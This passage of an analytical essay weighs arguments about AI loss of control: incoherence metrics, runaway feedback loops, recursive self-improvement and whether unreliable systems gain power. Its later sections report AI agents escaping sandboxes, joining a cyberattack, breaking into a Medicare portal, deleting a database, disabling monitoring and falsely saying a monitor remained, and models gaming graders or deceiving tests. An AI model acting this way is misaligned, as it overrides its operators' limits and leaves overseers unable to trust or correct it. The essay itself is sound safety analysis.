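Shortly after the study came out, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objected that the study's technical term, error incoherence, had little to do with ordinary incoherence. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of this model's error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever makes a mistake. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. Error incoherence describes the mix of a system's errors, but not how many there are or how purposefully the system behaves when it succeeds.

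Another objection in the post is that bias can come from a lack of ability. If a model always chooses the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, it probably has a misconception, not a secret goal. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment were heavily biased because they could not follow the path. Error incoherence therefore can't distinguish a drone that can't see from one that targets people in hats if both fail consistently.

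In a reply, one of the researchers agreed with some of the criticism and wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. They had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single run are related. They also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence.

A later reply attributed the faults of the accompanying blog post to haste but defended the study. It argued that even when a model's errors are tiny, it is better for them to be mostly variance, because the bad behaviour is then less likely to be consistent across copies of the model or over time. It also pointed out that companies are trying hard to reduce total error but making little effort to change the share of it that is variance.

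The revised post by Hägele and colleagues is more careful. It uses the term "error incoherence" and calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where the original called them evidence. The heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" became "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". A new paragraph explains that the method needs well-defined targets, so it can't confidently measure open-ended goals or hidden objectives. But the revision dropped the original's sensible warning that incoherent AI isn't safe AI. The paper still predicts that advanced systems are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

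In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found a more serious problem with the results on model size. For the multiple-choice questions behind those results, error incoherence on a question is approximately

(1 − m) / (1 − g),

where m is the share of runs that give the model's most common answer and g is the share that give the right answer. If the most common answer is right, m equals g and the score is 1, however rarely the model slips. A model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine therefore gets the highest possible score for incoherence. One that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, and the right answer once, scores 0.125.

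The software tests have a milder form of the same problem. If an agent passes a test in a share q of its runs, the formula Hägele and colleagues use gives an error of 1 − q and a variance of q(1 − q), so its error incoherence is q. On any single test, an agent that passes more often counts as more incoherent.

Graham and colleagues tried four other measures on the same multiple-choice data, including how often two runs disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. This is good evidence that larger models are not more of a hot mess in any sense most people would recognise. It doesn't refute the finding about longer reasoning, which also appeared when the researchers compared runs of the same model on the same question.

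### Accidents, bad objectives or no reassurance

Hägele and colleagues expect failures that look like industrial accidents. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. A reply on LessWrong, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026), argues that such accidents have three different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it received thousands of words earlier. It may never check for a danger that one question would have revealed. Or it may have all the relevant information and do the harmful thing anyway.

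The reply predicts that lost instructions explain most of the increase in incoherence with longer reasoning. It suggests testing this by repeating the instruction just before the decision and seeing whether the agent behaves better. If it does, better engineering might prevent many of these accidents. Such an accident can be terrible, but it isn't by itself a loss of control, because people can usually still correct or switch off the system.

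Hägele and colleagues also conclude that people should worry relatively more about specifying the wrong objective in training. They divide bias into this misspecification and the gap between what training rewards and what the model does. As models improve, that gap and their variance should both shrink. But there is no reason to expect greater capability to reduce misspecification, which could then make up most of the remaining error. Their experiments had almost no misspecification, because the right answers were what people wanted.

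The o3 snapshots that broke their promises to please a grader may be an example. They failed 40 per cent of the time early in training and 87 per cent late. If we treat these rates as coming from repeated runs of a single task, the formula for software tests gives an error incoherence of 0.60 early and 0.13 late. In this one training run, then, more training made the failure both more common and more consistent, which is the opposite of a hot mess.

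Other critics doubt that incoherence is reassuring. One reply to the 2023 post rewrites its argument from the point of view of an amoeba. By that argument, amoebas need not fear humans pursuing goals that conflict with theirs, because humans are a hot mess by an amoeba's standards. Yet people kill amoebas all the time with soap and bleach, mostly without noticing. Humans are so much more powerful than amoebas that the difference in coherence hardly matters.

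Lauro Langosco, who led the CoinRun research, suggested asking how much a system influences its surroundings. Humans are inconsistent, but they build roads and helicopters, which would be very unlikely to appear unless somebody tried to make them. A system that is good enough at achieving outcomes can be dangerous even if its objectives are complicated and hard to describe.

In another reply, general competence is intelligence multiplied by coherence. If intelligence rises tenfold while coherence halves, competence still rises fivefold. On this view, companies select for competence, so a system too incoherent to take over the world would also struggle to compete in the market with more coherent systems.

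The amoeba argument shows that a powerful system can harm its victims without being more coherent than they are. The system may still need some coherence, since someone had to carry out a fairly long plan to build the soap factory.

### How long an aim has to last

Hägele and colleagues measured consistency between runs, but a dangerous plan mainly needs consistency within a single run. If a thousand copies of an AI system each picked one of many wrong aims at random and stuck to it for a month, most of the error across the copies could be variance, even though each copy was single-minded.

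If a thousand copies of an AI system had different aims, they would be less dangerous than if they shared one, because they would often get in each other's way. But they might still agree about intermediate steps. If instrumental convergence is even partly right, they could all have a use for more computing power and a reason to avoid being shut down, just as a person whose ambitions change every year still has a use for money.

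Companies are also working on the kind of consistency needed to carry out a plan. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that developers increasingly train for coherence directly, for example by teaching models to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. It also suggests that groups of agents will increase the pressure for coherence, since each agent has to be predictable enough for the others to plan around it.

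Recent models contradict themselves less, at least in some ways. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) looked for mismatches such as giving an event a 60 per cent chance but refusing a bet on it at odds of 2 to 1, and found far fewer of them in the most capable models. Graham and colleagues asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 175 questions, 20 times each. They chose clear questions that either had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, so that a sensible system would have little reason to contradict itself. A second AI model then grouped the answers into mutually incompatible positions. On average, the models gave the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question.

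These results don't show that the models have stable values. Graham and colleagues designed their test to catch only glaring contradictions, and warn that a model with a good score may still be incoherent. They also cite a study by Ajayi and co-authors in which models at every level of capability often failed an elementary check of whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved version of A to B. Other studies they cite found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing, and that its stated preferences don't predict its behaviour on real tasks.

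Models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave are much less consistent. Graham and colleagues used other researchers' method to test a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, a kind of training that also makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Asked 20 times who it was, the model gave five incompatible identities. This inconsistency more likely comes from the training method than from misalignment itself. Graham and colleagues also trained two other models to give politically slanted answers about economics, and when they mixed ordinary examples into the training data, the contradictions fell back to normal levels.

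Presupposition (c) therefore requires only modest consistency. Critics are right that nobody has shown that advanced AI will pursue one fixed goal in everything it does, and the extreme version of the paperclip story requires something like that. Most other ways of losing control to a capable agent require much less. For example, an agent copying itself beyond its operators' reach would have to keep the same aim only until it had finished.

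## Runaway feedback and how much competence it needs

A feedback loop, in which a system's output affects its later input, can carry the system far from what people want even if it has no aims. The loop runs away when each pass pushes the result further in the same direction. Raji and colleagues list runaway feedback beside misspecified objectives among the fears that assume AI works. Their paragraph is about an agent too intelligent to control, so they probably had in mind AI that improves itself. But a system doesn't have to be clever to run away. Police software can do it by learning from patrols that it sent out, and trading programs can do it by reacting to each other.

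### Software that shapes its own data

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. The crime that patrols find there goes into the records the software uses next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn of coloured balls.

Suppose one officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every day the software draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of that colour.

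Say a visit to A turns up a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent. B then has 11/21 of the crime, or 52.4 per cent, and ought to get that share of the patrols. If b is B's current share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is

0.11b / (0.11b + 0.10(1 − b)).

| B's share of the balls | Chance that the next new ball is B's |
|---|---|
| 50.0% | 52.4% |
| 52.4% | 54.8% |
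| 54.8% | 57.1% |
| 90.0% | 90.8% |

Even an urn that starts with the correct share tends to drift away from it, because 54.8 per cent of the new balls are black. The software in effect counts B's extra crime twice, once because B has more of it and again because the officer is there more often. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share ends up at 100 per cent with probability 1, so in the long run the officer stops visiting A, even though A has nearly half the crime.

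If the two areas have exactly the same crime rate, luck determines the long-run split of the patrols. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, and the software never detects that the rates are the same.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with figures from Oakland, California. The two areas with the most past incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and the estimated numbers of drug crimes per day were 3.69 and 2.82. The first area should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but in the model it eventually received all of them. The researchers then ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol, a commercial product that police in Los Angeles and other cities used. Its allocations varied widely between simulations and did not settle at the right share. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the urn model's error but did not eliminate it.

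If the officer goes to A on 90 per cent of days, a simple remedy is for the software to ignore 90 per cent of the crimes found there and only 10 per cent of those found in B. If crime rates are equal, both areas then add balls to the urn at the same speed, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In the simulations, this correction brought both the urn and PredPol close to the right shares.

The simulations test the software under favorable conditions, because they assume that officers and residents record crime in proportion to how much there is. The correction might not work with real police records, which are often skewed.

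So this loop needs hardly any competence. It happens because the software is too crude to correct for where the police have been looking, and better software would stop it. Raji and colleagues cite the same paper when they argue that crime prediction is practically impossible, but they don't cite it in the paragraph on runaway feedback.

A police chief can cancel the contract, so the loop alone is not a loss of control. But the chief may see no reason to cancel, because the records would show plenty of crime in B and hardly any in A, just as the software predicted. Hiring and lending programs can mislead their users in the same way, since an employer never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

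### Programs that react to each other

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, an event now known as the Flash Crash. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed it in their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Traders were already nervous when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts on an earlier occasion, when it combined manual trading with programs that considered price.

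High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. The trouble spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

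Such a loop can sustain itself if each sale leads to more than one further sale. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading over the next minute. The program will then sell 0.09m contracts in response, which is more than one if m is above about 11. Below that, the effect dies away. The real market was much more complicated, but the threshold doesn't depend on how intelligent any of the programs is.

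The Flash Crash did depend on programs that worked in a narrow sense. The fund's program sold what its owner had told it to sell, with an objective that left out the price, and the high-frequency traders' programs were very fast. People also had to give these programs direct access to the market. Nobody had to build a program that understood the market as a whole, and none of the programs had a crash as its objective. This is close to Wiener's worry about machines that act too fast for their operators, although no single machine was responsible.

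It ended when an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. People regained control quickly and easily only because the exchange had installed the safeguard beforehand. A human supervisor could hardly have worked out what was happening in time.

Teams of AI agents can form similar loops. In Vaid's experiments, described earlier, agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat themselves. This would leave more cheats on the record for other agents to copy.

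### The threshold for self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". AI companies now call the process recursive self-improvement. Raji and colleagues are right that it needs competence, because an AI system that is bad at AI research cannot improve its successor.

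Competence at research is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion. Suppose AI systems become 10 per cent better at AI research, and this makes a further improvement possible. Let r be the size of the next improvement as a fraction of the one before, and assume every round takes equally long.

- If r is 0.5, the following rounds add 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. The improvements shrink towards nothing, and the total gain is about 21 per cent.
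- If r is 1, every round adds 10 per cent, which is steady exponential growth.
- If r is 1.2, the rounds add 10, 12 and 14.4 per cent, and the tenth adds about 52 per cent.

Growth accelerates by itself only if r is greater than 1, so that each improvement leads to a larger one. The value of r need not stay constant. It could fall as researchers use up the easy ideas or run short of computers for experiments, and rise when AI can do a kind of work that only people could do before.

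When r is below 1, AI can still speed up AI research, but the feedback doesn't run away. If r is 0.5, for example, each small improvement that people discover ends up worth about twice as much, because AI builds on it. Evidence that AI is speeding up research is therefore not yet evidence of an explosion.

### How much of the research AI does

In *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the figure for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also depended on the type of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

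It is tempting to conclude that AI now does about half of the research. Even if it did, the effect on speed would be modest. If AI instantly did a share a of the working time and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go

1 / (1 − a)

times as fast. Removing 46 per cent of the time leaves 54 per cent, so the work could go at most 1.85 times as fast.

| Share of working time removed | Greatest possible speed-up |
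|---|---|
| 23% | 1.3 times |
| 46% | 1.85 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the speed-up comes when AI can do nearly all of the tasks, because the few it can't do limit how fast the work gets done. Raising the share it can do from 23 to 46 per cent makes the work about 1.4 times as fast, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent makes the work ten times as fast.

OpenAI's 46 per cent is the success rate for tasks of one length that researchers chose to give to an agent, not a share of working time. People who expect an agent to fail will often do the job without it, and the figure excludes that work. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may not be purely a gain in capability. The figure also excludes the time people spend describing tasks, checking results and clearing up after failures.

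For an earlier post under the same title, from September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The November comparison uses an updated method. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These tasks would not count as unaided, but the agent may still have saved a lot of time on them, so the 46 per cent could also understate how much agents help.

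The September post also breaks down the agents' output using Epoch AI's taxonomy of research work, which lists over sixty tasks in six categories. High-level planning was still a minimal part of that output. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, as the formula suggests.

Researchers' opinions point to a moderate benefit. EconoTimes reports that, in answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the agents. This implies that 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without them, or about 1.67 times as much each. At Anthropic, contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates in one of the organisation's research *Notes* that this implies a benefit of more than twofold,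 well short of eightfold, for individual researchers under standard economic assumptions.

### Open-ended research

Whether r can exceed 1 depends largely on the work that agents are not yet doing alone. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies, argues that the usual tests miss this work. In many of these tests over the past year, agents made progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, which led to speculation that recursive self-improvement was near. But the tasks are narrow, so the results are little evidence of how well agents would do research whose success is hard to verify. The essay's two case studies are also a small sample, and weak evidence of what agents will be able to do in a year.

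Even in programming, work that passes a test may not be useful. Another of METR's *Notes*, from March, looked at recent agents' repairs that had passed the automatic tests in a version of SWE-bench. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

Unreliability is less of an obstacle in research than in many jobs, because a company can discard the ideas that fail if it can afford the tests and can tell which ideas work. This is harder to tell when the tests let bad work through.

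### Whether progress is speeding up

If AI were already improving AI substantially, progress as a whole should be accelerating. One way to check is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ.

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token before seeing it. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and suggested that companies use the measure to set shared safety standards.

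The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers use more data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

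There is a more ordinary explanation for this striking change. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the company's president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI released a backlog of human work and then caught up on scale. The loss should then soon fall more slowly again as the backlog runs out, whereas self-improvement should keep it falling fast. Nine months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

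Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point about loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, which has also fallen over time.

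METR looked for more direct evidence inside Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the company's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but found no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

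The writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models had a similar acceleration, also about twofold, when the company introduced reasoning models in 2024, and coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, so their acceleration in late 2025 may be the same change happening later. If AI were strongly accelerating research, one might expect OpenAI's progress to have sped up a second time.

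A twofold acceleration that AI did cause would still be compatible with r at 0.5.

### Forecasts

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027. Kwa built a simpler version of the group's forecasting model and described it in METR's *Notes* in February 2026. The simpler model predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032.

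OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a September post, it said it had already reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. But the 2028 date is a target, not a forecast, and people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

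None of the evidence so far measures r well. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, ask how much faster AI would progress with a million AI researchers, each better than the best human. They find that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and recommend experiments. An experiment could measure, for example, how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computers. If every new idea needs a large training run to test it, a million researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computing time.

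A loop in which AI improves AI therefore does require competence, but less than the functionality critique implies. The systems have to be good at raising capability, which companies can measure and reward, but they don't have to carry out every objective that developers declare. If they are better at making models more capable than at making models follow instructions, the loop could make the alignment problem worse. OpenAI acknowledged in its September post that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full self-improvement.

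For now people are still part of the loop and can interrupt it. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A company can stop one project quickly, but the research as a whole tends to continue through other projects. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The computing power devoted to models of that class fell by 59 per cent within a week, but work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.

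Even without an explosion, faster research would leave less time to prepare. If AI doubled the pace at which models become more capable but did not speed up work on controlling them, ten years of preparation would have to fit into five. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will work on alignment too. These researchers would need to be as useful in alignment as they are in programming, but a computer can check whether a program runs much more easily than whether a model can be trusted.

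## Whether unreliable systems are given power

An AI system can do only as much damage as its access to the world allows. One reply to the fear of losing control accepts that future AI may be very capable, and may even have the wrong aims, but denies that anyone would put such a system in charge of something important. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

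### The paperclip errand

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but think this leads to a loss of control only if capability first turns into power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it safe aims, which is called alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment as the main defence, but think people can limit how much power AI systems get.

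Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a small version of Bostrom's story, in which somebody asks a robot to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organisations try a new technology on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones, so a machine with so little common sense would never be given a factory to run. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to favour caution, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

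A deceptive system is a harder case, since it would do its tasks perfectly and misbehave only once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers already test for deception and can examine the inside of a model, and advances in AI make deception easier to detect as well as to commit. A deceptive system that went undetected would still face defences outside the model, such as secure infrastructure and financial controls.

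The argument depends on four claims:

1. Organisations try a system on minor tasks before they give it consequential ones.
2. A system that is dangerous will fail at the minor tasks, or other checks will expose it.
3. When that happens, organisations withhold power until they have fixed the problem.
4. A system can't do serious harm before somebody deploys it.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the last claim less bluntly, writing that AI's risks come primarily from deployment rather than development. They also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and different pressures, and this is a large exception in an argument about which systems get power.

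### Faulty systems with real power

The functionality critique's own evidence counts against the first claim. Michigan's fraud detector, Idaho's benefits formula and the predictive policing software in American cities all had power over people's lives even though no one had shown that they worked.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a medical example themselves. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed very accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis. In testing, therefore, it was partly predicting what a doctor had already noticed.

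Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story to explain why hospitals and similar institutions adopt complex AI slowly. But the hospitals in the story did adopt the tool, after it had passed a test.

The two sceptical arguments therefore make opposite predictions about institutions. Raji and colleagues argue that institutions often buy AI that doesn't work because they assume it does, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think such AI will not be widely adopted. If institutions are as careless as the 283 cases suggest, they could easily give too much power to a capable but unreliable system. Michigan's reliance on MiDAS is hard to explain if institutions are as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

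Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the kind of neural network behind today's language models. This is good evidence that institutions that make consequential decisions are slow to adopt advanced AI, but it doesn't show that the systems they do adopt have proved reliable, since Idaho's formula was simple and still wrong.

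A better way to reconcile the two arguments is to ask who bears the consequences when a system fails. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies in many industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, once competed by neglecting safety because the harm fell on other people. The self-driving car industry has rewarded safety more. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence after a worse safety record and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. It is easy to tell which company's car was in a crash. Social media companies have faced much less pressure over safety because it is difficult to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

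Benefits software is more like social media. Wrongly refusing a claim may save the agency money, and the person who loses the benefit had no say in choosing the software. Trying a system on minor tasks first therefore catches failures that harm its adopter much better than failures that harm other people.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, disputes the point about business sense. It argues that the leading AI companies are racing each other, which gives them a reason to keep building models that make errors if this lets them move faster. Employees who care about safety may feel this pressure most, because many of them believe that the best protection is for a careful company to reach superintelligence first. The reply adds that AI already has consequential access, since the American armed forces use it widely and many people let it answer their email and text messages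 without checking the replies.

The military example falls outside the scope of Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis, but an army's mistakes would matter more than any other organisation's. The email example is weaker, because a bad reply to a friend is the kind of small failure people are supposed to learn from.

### What a passed test proves

Suppose a system misbehaves on a share q of its tasks, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n tests without misbehaving is

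(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a system completes n errands without misbehaving, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/n. A clean record over 300 errands therefore rules out only rates of one in a hundred or higher. Ruling out a rate of one in ten million would take about 30 million errands without a failure.

Companies now use agents so much that such low rates matter. When OpenAI looked for past misbehaviour in 2026, it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the company has acknowledged dozens of incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. Even a hundred incidents in a billion runs would be a rate of one in ten million. Many of those runs probably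 gave the agent no opportunity to misbehave, so the rate in riskier work must be higher, but a few hundred errands would still be unlikely to include an incident.

More tests don't help if the system behaves differently in tests. Suppose 100 systems are each tested on 50 errands. Ninety are safe, five take instructions too literally, and five are deceptive and behave well until they have power. Each over-literal system fails one errand in ten, so its chance of passing all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The tests will almost certainly expose all five over-literal systems, but they won't expose any of the deceptive ones. Once the exposed systems are removed, the deceptive share rises from 5 to 5.3 per cent.

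Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on a system's performance on minor tasks to catch deception. Their other defences depend on how well developers can inspect models and how secure everyone else's computers are, rather than on how organisations adopt technology. In Apollo Research's experiments, whether a late snapshot of o3 kept its promise depended largely on what it had learned about its grader, so good behaviour under observation is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

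A system can also pass a test without deceiving anyone if it isn't yet good enough to do harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. One task was to find a faster way to train a small language model. The model's instructions were to post the results only in the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was using were to post them on an open website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour getting past its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access.

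Earlier models had stopped trying to post the results when the sandbox blocked them. Testers would have seen a harmless failure, even though the models were already making the mistake about which instruction to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that bad judgment becomes apparent early, while the stakes are low, but it may look like mere incompetence until the system becomes more persistent.

OpenAI concedes that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use. It had already tested the long-running model, and the new failures appeared only when a limited group of staff began to use it. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the original tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably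 more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

This is close to the gradual process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and here it seems to have worked. But the company found the problem by letting the model do real work, so people had to notice the failures and be able to undo them.

### Harm before release

Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 involved systems that no customer had ever used. This suggests that AI's risks don't come mainly from deployment, and that a company can't safely experiment without limits in its laboratory and leave its main safety decision until the day of release.

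Kahn reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July, and that hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, this happened during internal tests of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full risk. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

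Developers are supposed to test a system before giving it power, but a test of hacking ability has to give it some, and more realistic tests tend to be more dangerous. Developers have to turn off safeguards to learn what the model could do for somebody who removed them, which leaves only the test environment's isolation to protect everyone outside.

Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had accidentally given them an internet connection, so they did not have to escape.

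OpenAI's policies changed over the year to reflect this. In May, its *Frontier Governance Framework* applied its assessment of the most serious risks to released models, and to internal models only in some cases. By August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. The company had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier, because a decision about release can't prevent harm during training.

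### The record of 2025 and 2026

The best evidence for the adoption argument is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks it had permission to do.

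This is better evidence than the robot's errand, because the tests seem to have caught deception as well as clumsiness. It also counts against the prediction that a company racing its competitors will put up with a faulty model. But one shelved model shows only that tests can stop a release, and we still don't know how many problems they miss. In the following weeks, agents running on two related models misbehaved while doing routine work inside the company.

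There are more cases on the other side, starting in 2025 with the Replit assistant that deleted a live database against its instructions. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then succeeded with the Medicare portal. Unreliable systems are dangerous when they can easily try again after failing, as this one did.

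On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was not supposed to have internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. It was the first such case OpenAI had reported since tightening its controls on 18 August. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the shutdown failure.

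In two cases from October, AI agents disabled monitoring. The first agent was repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat, and it took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. The second was moving a program and removed its monitor to match another version of the code, then falsely told the user that the monitor was still there. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. OpenAI did not rate either incident among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

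| Incident | What people declared | What happened | Ability or aim? | Did people regain control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit assistant, 2025 | Help with software and leave the live database alone | It deleted the database | Probably aim, though it may have lost track of the instruction | Yes, but only after the deletion |
| Long-running OpenAI model, 2026 | Post results only in the internal chat | It posted them publicly | Both: it followed the wrong instruction, then worked around a barrier | Yes, but outsiders had already used the results |
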